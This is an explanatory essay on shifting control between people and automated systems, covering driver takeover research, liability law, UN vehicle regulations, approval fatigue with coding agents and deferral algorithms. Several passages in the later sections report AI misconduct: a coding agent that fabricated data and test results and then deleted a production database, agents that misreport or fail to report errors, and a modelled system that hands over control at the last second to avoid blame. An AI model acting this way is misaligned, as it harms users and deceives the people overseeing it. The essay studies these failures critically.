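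The difference in fault might be reasonable, because a software mistake could recur in thousands of cars, while a human's mistake may be a lapse. The difference in compensation is harder to defend, because compensation is supposed to make up for the injury, which was identical. Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against self-driving cars. If they are right, someone who sensibly lets a safer self-driving car drive could face more liability than someone who chooses to drive.

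People seem to blame a human more for what happens after taking over from a machine than after taking over from another person. Avery ran experiments with people eligible for jury service, using a crash by a partly self-driving car and a racially biased bail decision made with the help of an algorithm. When a machine handed control to a human, participants put most of the fault on the human, even when that person had little chance of performing well. When one human handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally between the two. The pattern held whether Avery asked about fault, blame, legal liability or cause.

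Participants also assigned more fault to a party if they thought it more capable of moral judgement. Avery suspects this explains what he calls "fumble bias", but a correlation can't establish that. People might instead expect a human who hands over control to share responsibility for making sure the other person is ready, and not expect this of a machine.

These findings fit the earlier experiments in which adding a human supervisor reduced blame for the machine and its manufacturer. Real juries may be less lenient. The jury in McGee's case assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla. In another of Avery's studies, teaching participants about handovers seemed to correct part of the bias. A judge could do the same for jurors through expert evidence or instructions.

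### Doctors who overrule an AI

A doctor who receives advice from an AI decides whose judgement will control the treatment. In malpractice cases, courts compare the doctor with a reasonable doctor in the same position, so customary practice matters a great deal.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how jurors might apply this standard. They asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose choice of drug dose harms a patient. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following it. When it recommended something unusual, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected it. Participants appear to have given credit both for providing standard care and for following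 the AI's advice, and a doctor who receives unusual advice can do only one of these.

A second opinion from an AI may increase radiologists' legal risk more than it reduces it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 people about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. For the brain bleed, about 73% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 56% if no AI was involved. If the AI had missed it too, the figure was 50%, not significantly lower than with no AI.

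Radiologists can reasonably be expected to take an AI's warning seriously, but jurors can't tell whether ignoring a particular warning was careless unless they know the AI's false-alarm rate. A hospital that expects verdicts against radiologists who ignore the AI may encourage its radiologists to follow every warning, even if this leads to unnecessary tests.

### Statutes that move responsibility with control

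Some legislatures have written rules for who is responsible while a vehicle drives itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who could take control but isn't driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, that person commits no offence for how the vehicle drives. The protection ends if the vehicle issues a valid demand to take control and the time for responding runs out. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as having insurance, and a regulator can penalise the company responsible for the system.

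In 2025 the British government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the immunity does not yet protect drivers in December 2026.

The older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. But the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the vehicle start driving itself when this was not appropriate. The liability rules have been in force since 2021, but they apply only to vehicles that the government recognises as automated, and it had recognised none when Parliament passed the 2024 Act.

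Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, someone who switches on a highly automated driving function still counts as the driver, even while not steering. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to resume control without undue delay when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. A 2021 amendment allows driverless vehicles in approved areas, with a person called the technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely.

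In Germany, crash victims don't have to prove who was in control to get compensation. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even without being at fault, up to a maximum amount. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut this, for example by showing that the automated driving function was suitable for the road and that there was no reason to take over.

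### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement?

Suppose Jane is reading while her car drives itself, and she looks up to see it heading for a flooded underpass. The car has not asked her to take over. Under the British Act, she would not commit a driving offence by leaving it in control, but under German law the water could be an obvious circumstance that required her to act.

The British rule is more predictable. Jane knows before she sets off that she can read until the car signals her to take over, and she doesn't have to rely on a jury to appreciate how hard it is to take over without warning. This protects her against the bias that Avery found. But it also protects someone who watches the car drive into danger and could easily have stopped it. Under the German rule, a court can hold that person responsible, but this means the court decides after a crash what was obvious before it.

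Fixed rules also treat people alike even when their abilities differ. A time limit that suits most drivers may be too short for someone with slow reactions, and it may excuse a quick driver who had time to spare. A court that judges each case can consider what warning the driver received and whether anyone could have acted on it, but this may take years. More than six years passed between McGee's crash and the verdict, and the appeal is still to come.

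A fixed rule seems best for the moments around a takeover, provided that a request to take over is valid only if an ordinary driver could respond in time. People need to know in advance when they must pay attention, because they can't work out their legal position in a few seconds. The decision to switch the system on is better judged case by case. Drivers usually have time to think about it, and whether it was careless depends on the road, their own condition and what the manufacturer had told them. The exception in Britain's 2018 Act allows this, because a court can consider all of these factors when deciding what was "appropriate".

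## What must a takeover request do before responsibility can pass to a person?

In Britain and Germany, a driver's legal duties change when the car issues a takeover request. Whether that is fair depends on what she can do in the next few seconds. Suppose Jane is reading on a tablet while her level 3 car drives along a motorway, and a takeover request sounds. She has to notice it, look up, understand the scene, choose what to do and move her hands and feet to the controls. Then she has to act and steady the car.

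### From the signal to a steady car

Researchers measure the time to different points in this sequence. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, list four: when the driver's gaze first moves, when their eyes reach the road, when their hands reach the wheel, and when they intervene by braking or steering. "Takeover time" usually means the last of these.

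*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), distinguishes two possible starting points for manual driving: the first physical sign of re-engagement, such as a hand on the wheel, and the first conscious input. Studies usually count an input as conscious once the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake more than 10% of the way. The reviewers prefer to measure the first conscious input because the time to the first touch hardly varies between situations and may be mostly reflex.

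A driver can press the brake a little without knowing what is ahead. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) therefore divides simulated takeovers into reaction, control and recovery phases. Recovery can take much longer than reaction. In two simulator experiments, *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) found that drivers needed eight to ten seconds after taking over to steady the car's path and speed. Their heart rate and skin conductance took longer to settle, though a driver may still drive well with a raised heart rate.

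### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. The table shows how much various conditions changed the average when researchers compared them within the same study.

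| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long lead time instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Having eyes closed beforehand, instead of being alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Getting a request, instead of having to spot the hazard unaided | −0.58 s |
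| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A request with sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The evidence on traffic also conflicts. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers, perhaps because traffic makes drivers more alert.

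Average takeover times reveal little about the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, and conditions that raise the average also tend to increase the variation between drivers. The averages leave out drivers who never responded, so the true figures are worse. Nearly all of the studies also used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

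Drivers can take over quickly and still drive badly. In the review of 51 studies, shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. This doesn't mean that reacting quickly causes crashes, since drivers react fastest when a crash is already close. But a manufacturer can't show that its takeover requests work just by showing that drivers respond quickly.

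*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) pooled 51 experiments to study the speed and quality of takeovers. It found that drivers took over less well after doing another task, especially one that used the same abilities as driving, such as reading, which uses the eyes. It found only weak evidence that short lead times also made takeovers worse. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018), based on 753 simulated takeovers, found that lead time, traffic and repetition strongly affected performance, while other tasks explained little of the variation. In all its experiments, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane. Lead time may matter a great deal in that situation, and its effect may be harder to detect when researchers pool very different situations.

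Experiments from 2025 suggest that how well a takeover goes also depends on the driver. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the best predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, drivers chose what to do while the car drove, and how they switched between activities helped to predict how well they took over. Two drivers who were both "reading" may therefore not be equally ready to take over.

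### Designing the request

The lead time is the time between the takeover request and the hazard or the system's limit. Many experiments allow seven seconds, but some researchers have found that drivers are still poorly aware of their surroundings after that long. The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommend lead times of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended lead time was six seconds longer. Most of the lead time is therefore for what drivers do after their first input.

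More time isn't always better, because drivers may dismiss a request as a false alarm if it comes long before any visible danger. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a suitable margin. This is sensible in principle, but nobody has yet established how large the margin should be for different drivers and situations, and a car that overestimates how quickly its driver can take over would give that driver less time than they need.

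Some cars give drivers almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in 2025, tested two real vehicles as they drifted out of their lane. On average, one requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who was relying on the request could hardly have moved a hand in that time.

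Sound and vibration are worth including because a driver who is looking at a tablet can miss a light. Vibration also works when the driver is listening to something. There is less evidence that giving more information in the request helps. Weaver and DeLucia found that the kinds of information support tested so far made no difference to performance, and Zhang and colleagues found that signals pointing towards the hazard didn't speed up takeovers, though they might improve what drivers do next. It is still worth stating why the car is giving up control. If Jane hears "stopped vehicle ahead", she knows what risk she is taking on, so it is fairer to expect her to deal with it.

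A car can also check whether the driver is fit to take over before it relies on her. Cameras can detect closed eyes or an empty seat, but they can't measure working memory or show whether a driver who is looking at the road understands what she sees. Monitoring is therefore better at showing that a driver is unfit than that she is ready.

The car could also return control gradually, for example by continuing to help with steering until the driver is steady. Drivers in the experiments by Gruden and colleagues needed eight to ten seconds, which is a good argument for a gradual return. However, none of the pooled results above compares gradual with sudden transfers. Sharing the steering could also leave the driver unsure how much of it she is doing, and it would make it harder to say who was in control if the car crashed.

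Practice may help more than a better signal. Drivers took over one second faster the second time, and Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers over inventing new kinds of request. They would also forbid handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display instead. A manufacturer that lets Jane hold a tablet should expect her to respond more slowly and allow a longer lead time.

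### The sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for approving cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h without supervision. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand, and sets out what must happen before and after it:

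1. The car monitors the driver throughout. It counts her as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking, deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have each shown this within the last 30 seconds. If not, it warns her, and issues a transition demand if the warning has gone on for 15 seconds. It also issues one if she unfastens her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second.
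2. If the car knows in advance that it will have to stop driving, for instance at a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to come to a standstill first if she doesn't respond. If the event is unexpected, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.
3. The car keeps driving during the demand. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. Any film or game on its own screens shuts off.
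4. The demand becomes more insistent within four seconds.
5. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure it may begin this immediately.

The car must also brake or swerve in an emergency, even during a transition demand. It must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond, but an unexpected obstacle may be much less than ten seconds away. The regulation therefore leaves the car responsible for driving until the driver takes over.

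Four seconds is a reasonable time to escalate because the average driver in the pooled studies had responded by then, so a louder signal mainly reaches the slow drivers. The availability check is weaker, because a driver who blinked and moved her head 20 seconds ago can count as available, whatever she has been thinking about since.

A driver can end automated driving by braking, accelerating or steering only if she is holding the wheel. This prevents an accidental press of the pedal from switching the system off, but holding the wheel doesn't show what she has understood.

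Newer UN rules had not replaced this sequence by December 2026. UN Regulation No. 171, which is in force, covers level 2 assistance, where the person drives throughout. A 2025 supplement to Regulation No. 157, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), mainly concerns terminology and lane changes.

A much broader regulation on automated driving systems, expected to be No. 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice, the draft arrived on 28 July 2026 and will count as adopted unless countries object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect it to take effect in January 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the regulation relies less on fixed tests and more on manufacturers' evidence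 that their systems are safe and on-road monitoring. That could allow lead times to suit particular cars and roads, but it makes regulators more dependent on how manufacturers define a successful takeover.

### A quick answer that comes too early

Suppose Jane's car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when it detects a stationary lorry 210 metres ahead in its lane. It issues a takeover request, which gives her a lead time of seven seconds. The times below are invented, but her takeover time is about average.

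| Time after the request | What Jane does | Distance to the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Hears the signal | 195 m |
| 1.0 s | Looks up from her tablet | 180 m |
| 1.8 s | Puts a hand on the wheel | 156 m |
| 2.7 s | Presses the brake lightly, which switches the system off | 129 m |
| 4.9 s | Passes the last point at which full braking would stop the car in time | 64 m |
| 5.5 s | Realises that the lorry isn't moving, and brakes fully | 45 m |

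At 2.7 seconds, Jane assumes that the lorry is moving with the traffic. Her light touch on the brake barely slows the car, so she still has 45 metres left when she sees her mistake. With full braking of 7 m/s², a car needs

$$\frac{30^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 64 \text{ metres}$$

to stop from that speed. She hits the lorry at

$$\sqrt{30^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 45} \approx 16 \text{ metres per second},$$

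or about 59 km/h. A researcher measuring only takeover time would record a normal response of 2.7 seconds.

The car might have avoided the crash if Jane had not taken over. It was 129 metres from the lorry 2.7 seconds after the request, and could have stopped in 112.5 metres even with the gentler braking of a minimal risk manoeuvre. If it had kept driving, it would have been 90 metres from the lorry four seconds after the request. Regulation No. 157 would then have treated the collision risk as imminent and required an emergency manoeuvre. By responding promptly, Jane gave up that protection before she was ready to avoid the collision herself. A driver who ignored the request would have been safer, at least if the car's brakes and sensors were working.

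The request did not change who was driving, so if the car had hit something one second later, Jane would not have been the controller. She became the controller at 2.7 seconds, and from then on she can be responsible for mistakes she had a fair chance to avoid, such as swerving into the next lane without looking. But she didn't understand the danger until 5.5 seconds, when it was too late to stop. Beckers and colleagues define a driver's ability to take control as including perception, choice of action and the means to act. By that definition, she did not yet have that ability when her last chance to stop passed.

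Observers would probably blame her anyway, as they blamed the drivers in that study. A better reason to blame her would be that she contributed to her own slowness, perhaps by holding a tablet when the manual prohibited it. If she was doing only what the manufacturer allowed, the more important decision was to offer her control seven seconds from a stationary lorry and let a light touch on the brake complete the transfer.

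The manufacturer could fairly reply that seven seconds is a common lead time and that most drivers would have stopped. Jane had 4.3 seconds left after her first input, and in one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, a four-second margin kept collisions within the experiment's target. But a manufacturer that knows takeover times vary widely can foresee that some drivers will need longer. It could have kept the car braking until Jane pressed the pedal firmly or clearly steered round the lorry.

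Responsibility can pass to a person only if the request reaches her and leaves her enough time to understand the situation and act, and the automated system keeps the car safe in the meantime. She must also have taken control, or have declined a fair chance to do so. The time she needs depends on the hazard. Jane might be ready to hold her lane after three seconds, but ready to get past a stationary lorry only after ten.

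### Able but unwilling

Some drivers who could take over would rather not. If drivers aren't responsible until the time allowed for taking over has run out, they have a reason to wait, and Ju and Kim (2024) worried that this would make accidents worse. In *Willingness to take responsibility*, they asked 500 South Korean university students to imagine a level 3 car approaching a fork at 100 km/h, too fast to stop. One road leads off a cliff, and pedestrians are blocking the other. Half of the students watched a video of the drive and half read a description.

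When the car announced that it would go off the cliff, 88.2% of students said they would take over. When it was going to hit the pedestrians and save the driver, only 59.4% said they would. Students could also take over and still follow the road the car had chosen. Of those who wanted the same outcome as the car, 77.4% would take over to drive off the cliff themselves, but only 34.3% would take over to drive into the pedestrians.

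The published percentages imply that if the car was about to sacrifice them by driving off the cliff, about 240 of the 500 students would take over and steer into the pedestrians, while about 200 would take over and go off the cliff anyway. So the high takeover rate doesn't mean that the students agreed about what to do or would have improved the outcome.

Ju and Kim conclude that many people will leave a decision to the car to avoid responsibility, as long as they themselves are safe. That fits the second case well, because a student who wanted to survive could let the car hit the pedestrians. But the participants were young people answering a questionnaire with no time limit, and all of them considered the cliff first. Their answers may not predict what drivers would do in a few frightening seconds.

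The researchers suggest telling drivers when they are in danger, to encourage them to take over, and not telling them the car's intended path when they are safe. The first suggestion is reasonable if the danger is real. The second would hide from drivers that someone else may be about to die. A driver who didn't know the car was heading for pedestrians could hardly be blamed for leaving it in control. This design might therefore lead to more takeovers while making it less fair to hold anyone responsible for not taking over.

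### When approving becomes automatic

Software agents also ask people to step in, usually by requesting approval before they run a command, change a file or send a message. The agent can normally wait, so the person can take as long as she needs. But a click on "approve", like a hand on the wheel, shows that she responded, not that she understood.

The main danger is that frequent requests can create approval fatigue, the habit of approving without looking. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. A better test would mix a few harmful requests with the harmless ones and measure how often people rejected the harmful ones.

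Evidence from medicine suggests that the number of alerts itself affects how people respond to them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker and colleagues studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to computerised alerts. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. The researchers didn't assign the reminders at random, so harder cases could explain part of this, but they also found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. Carrying on is the easiest response both for clinicians, who do it by ignoring an alert, and for users of software agents, who do it by clicking "approve".

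Some people stop approving individual steps. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with hundreds of sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is closer to how a driver supervises a level 2 car, and they too can miss the moment to step in if their attention drifts.

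Repetition therefore has opposite effects in the two settings. Drivers get faster with practice, probably because they learn what to do and the requests in most experiments are genuine. People who approve hundreds of harmless commands mostly learn that nothing goes wrong when they click. Drivers would probably learn the same thing if their cars issued takeover requests as often as some agents ask for approval.

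An organisation that sends an employee 200 prompts a day can't fairly treat her approval of the one harmful command as a considered decision. She is more clearly responsible if the agent rarely asks for approval, explains what the command will do and whether she can undo it, and gives her time to check. If the prompt is only "run this script?", her approval shows that she let the agent continue, but the organisation should answer for designing a check that almost nobody could keep doing carefully.

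## How should an AI decide when to hand over, keep or take control?

An AI that is driving can keep control, ask a person to take over or bring the car to a stop. An AI that is watching a person drive can do nothing or override them. The basic rule for all these decisions is to compare what will probably happen from now on under each possible controller, counting the cost and danger of the transfer itself. If $c$ is the current controller, the AI should choose the controller $d$ with the lowest value of

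$$L(d) + T(c, d).$$

$L(d)$ is the expected harm over the rest of the task with $d$ in control. $T(c, d)$ is the expected harm added by the transfer, which is zero if the controller stays the same.

Because transfers add risk, the right choice can depend on who is already in control. Suppose the AI has a 3% chance of crashing on the rest of a trip and Jane has a 2% chance, but a transfer adds 2 percentage points. If the AI is driving, it should keep control, because handing over to Jane would raise the risk to 4%. If Jane is driving, she should keep control.

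The rule depends only on what could happen next. If the AI took a wrong turn and is now stuck in a narrow street, people can blame it for the turn, but that has no bearing on who should drive out. The rule is hard to apply because the AI seldom knows how well the person would do, or whether the person will respond at all.

### Comparing the model with the person

Many systems pass a case to a person whenever they are unsure of it, as the X-ray system in the study by Qi, Schölkopf and Jin did. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that this is the wrong test, because the person may be even less reliable on the same cases. Their alternative is learning to defer, in which a model learns both to make predictions and to recognise when the person would do better. For each case, training penalises the error of whoever ends up deciding:

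$$(1-s)\,\ell_{\text{model}} + s\,\ell_{\text{person}},$$

where $s$ is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't, and $\ell$ measures how wrong each one's answer is. The older method, rejection learning, puts a fixed penalty in place of $\ell_{\text{person}}$. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the person is equally reliable on every case, which people seldom are.

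Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising a type without pigment. Suppose it misses 30% of these cancers and the doctor misses 40% (invented figures). If the model deferred whenever it was unsure, it would pass all of these cases to the doctor, and more patients would go undiagnosed. With a disease that the doctor knows well, the model should defer even when it is fairly confident. A doctor who is biased against one group of patients should also get fewer of that group's cases.

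Madras and colleagues tested the method on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers. They suggest that a model could learn from the pooled decisions of many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes. That is practical, but a model trained on many drivers' decisions may be wrong about Jane, particularly when she is tired.

### Learning when to switch

Deferring a diagnosis is a single decision. A driver may take over and hand back several times, and each switch affects what happens next. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, therefore add up three costs over the whole journey:

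$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \bigl[\, c_{\text{env}}(s_t, a_t) + c_{\text{control}}(d_t) + c_{\text{switch}}(d_t, d_{t-1}) \,\bigr].$$

At each step $t$, the first term is the cost of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, for example from hitting an obstacle. The second is the cost of having controller $d_t$ in charge, which can reflect how tiring driving is for a person. The third is the cost of switching controllers. An algorithm searches for the switching policy with the lowest expected total cost.

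The algorithm starts with no information about how the human and the machine behave, or how the road responds to them. It estimates a range of plausible values for each and acts on the most favourable ones. The researchers prove that its total shortfall against the best possible policy grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. For a single human-machine team, this guarantee is weaker than that of a standard algorithm. The new algorithm has an advantage when many teams use similar roads, because what it learns about the road from one team helps all the others.

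Because the algorithm acts on the most favourable plausible values, it sometimes puts a controller in charge partly to test how well that controller performs. This is harmless in a simulator, where the researchers tested the algorithm. On a public road, it would put passengers and pedestrians at risk, and whoever deployed the algorithm would have to justify that choice of driver.

The researchers also assume, for simplicity, that switching control doesn't change how anyone behaves. But Gruden and colleagues found that drivers need eight to ten seconds to steady a car after taking over. A system that ignored this would overestimate how well the human drives in the seconds after a handover.

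### When nobody answers

Both methods assume that a person who receives control will use it. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe what happened when people didn't. Adjustable autonomy means that a system changes how much it decides for itself as circumstances change. Their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants, all called Friday, to reschedule meetings, order lunch and find speakers. At first, a Friday that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited for an answer while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers then made each Friday act alone if its user didn't reply within five minutes. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time ran out. Another delayed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times.

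One solution is to plan a sequence of steps in advance. The sequence written H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. A third kind of step, D, gains time by changing the arrangements, for instance by postponing a meeting once. The agent compares sequences by how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely the person is to answer by a given time, and how much waiting would harm everyone else.

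Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's guess is worth 4 on average. The user has a 60% chance of answering within five minutes. Waiting costs 1 if the user answers and 2 if the five minutes run out. The value of H(5)A is then

$$0.6 \times (10 - 1) + 0.4 \times (4 - 2) = 6.2,$$

compared with 4 if the agent decides at once. But if the agent's guess might cancel an important meeting, so that its average value is −20, the same plan is worth −3.4. The agent should then postpone the meeting rather than guess. A time limit is only as good as what the agent does when it expires.

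UN Regulation No. 157 follows the same pattern for cars. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car stops, which is usually safer than continuing to drive in conditions it can't handle.

The later version of Friday made thousands of these decisions over several months, and the researchers found them consistently sensible. Users still wanted a way to overrule the calculation, so the researchers let them forbid Friday from taking certain actions or require it to leave certain decisions to them.

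### Errors in clusters and busy supervisors

Newer research has mostly extended these methods. One extension drops the assumption that errors are independent, because an AI agent that misreads a file may build its next steps on the mistake. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) describe a coding session in which an agent looked for a script in the wrong place, then reported that a setup step was missing although it had already seen the code for it. They model the error rate as a baseline plus a gradually fading contribution from each past error.

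To test whether the error history helps predict errors, the researchers fitted models with and without it to records of coding agents. On 78 unseen sessions containing 52 errors, including the history improved the predicted timing by about 10 units of log-likelihood. This is a modest gain, making each error roughly 20% more likely under the better model. The model with the history also did better on a second dataset of 9,017 agent decisions. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional.

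In one study, researchers trained a system to choose when a human should take over from an AI agent, how carefully to check the agent's work and when to give control back. In simulations, the system did better than leaving either the human or the agent in control throughout. The simulations assume that checking makes further errors less likely and that the supervisor sees each error promptly. In practice, checking may not prevent further errors, and the supervisor may not see errors promptly because agents don't always report them.

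Even so, the model can help locate a bad decision about who should be in control. Yan and colleagues cite the Replit coding agent that deleted a production database in July 2025, after fabricating data and test results. By the time it deleted the database, nobody could usefully take over. When the agent fabricated data, people had a better opportunity to reconsider whether it should be in control.

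A second extension covers cases where one person supervises many agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that are missing a piece of information and can search for it or ask a human. Under the best policy, an agent that has finished everything else compares the number of failed searches with two thresholds to decide whether to search again or ask. An agent may also be able to withdraw a question while it waits, which changes the demand on the human. The right choice for one agent therefore depends on what the others need. The restaurant-booking company OpenTable, for example, can adjust its AI customer-service agents' thresholds for involving staff when it is short of people. Whoever does this decides, for many customers at once, that the AI will stay in control.

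### The late handover

All these methods can fail if the designer counts the wrong harm. Suppose an AI is approaching a hazard. If it keeps control, the chance of a crash is 0.3. If it hands over with one second's notice, the chance is 0.5, because the driver has too little time to understand the situation. If it had asked the driver to take over ten seconds earlier, the chance would have been 0.05.

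| What the AI does | Chance of a crash | Expected penalty if only crashes under the AI's control count | Expected penalty if all crashes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks ten seconds before the hazard | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Keeps control | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hands over with one second left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A system that is penalised only for crashes under its own control prefers a last-second handover, the most dangerous option, to keeping control. Asking the driver to take over early scores no better, since either handover avoids the penalty for a crash. If asking carries even a small penalty, such as one for disturbing the driver, the system will wait, because many hazards clear by themselves and it can always hand over just before a crash.

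A system judged on all crashes weighs the same cost properly. Let $q$ be the probability that the hazard is still there when the car reaches it, and $k$ the cost of disturbing the driver, measured as a fraction of the harm of a crash. If a handover adds no risk when the hazard clears, asking early is worthwhile when

$$k + 0.05q < 0.3q, \quad \text{or} \quad k < 0.25q.$$

If one hazard in fifty persists, the car should ask the driver to take over as long as disturbing the driver is less than half a percent as bad as a crash. If it did not ask in time and has one second left, it should keep control and brake as well as it can. Handing over at that point adds 0.45 to the probability of a crash, compared with asking in time. Of that increase, 0.25 comes from not asking earlier and 0.20 from handing over instead of braking.

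Counting crashes for a few seconds after a handover still lets the system avoid the penalty by handing over earlier. If the window is five seconds, for example, it can hand over six seconds before impact. A better penalty compares the result with what would have happened under the other choice. Nobody observes that alternative, but simulation can estimate it, and even a rough estimate is a better basis for the penalty than an exact count of crashes within the window.

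Driving systems do sometimes hand over control just before a crash. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA does not say that Tesla designed Autopilot to avoid blame, and a system may give up control late because it detects the danger late. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the drivers were supposed to be watching throughout. But anyone who judged these crashes only by who was in control at impact would have ignored Autopilot's part in them.

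A driver interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of how people understand semi-autonomous cars, said that the car hands back control and "you could theoretically drive off a cliff" if you aren't paying attention. According to the study, the car does this just when the driver, having relied on it, is likely to know least about the road.

### Taking control from a person

An override needs more justification than a handover, because it removes a choice that a person is making. Automatic emergency braking is the most common example. The car warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a group funded by American insurers, cars with this equipment run into the car in front about half as often as cars without it.

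NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets performance rules for future American cars. The brakes must act when a collision is "imminent", which NHTSA left undefined. This applies at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. Cars must avoid contact in track tests, pass two tests for false activation, and warn the driver when the system malfunctions. Manufacturers asked to be allowed a control whose only purpose is to turn the system off, but NHTSA refused.

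NHTSA projected that its automatic emergency braking standard would save at least 360 lives a year. But in November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed delaying the standard from 2029 to 2031, because 2025 model-year cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency also asked for data on the dangers of unexpected braking.

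Drivers also need protection from false braking. UN Regulation No. 152, in a copy published by MarkLines, lets them override the automatic braking system at any time through "a conscious action" such as steering or pressing the accelerator hard. A United Nations regulation for buses and trucks adds that false braking must not be so frequent that drivers switch the system off.

Pressing a pedal doesn't prove that the driver did it consciously, though, and the driver in the Katy crash said he had passed out. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) describes a similar difficulty at a United Nations meeting about a fatal crash in Paris. France cited news stories about false activations on real roads, and said its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. In reply, the manufacturers' association pointed out that the Paris car was going at 140 km/h in a city, and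 said drivers can suppress unwanted braking with the accelerator. But pressing the accelerator can also suppress braking that is needed.

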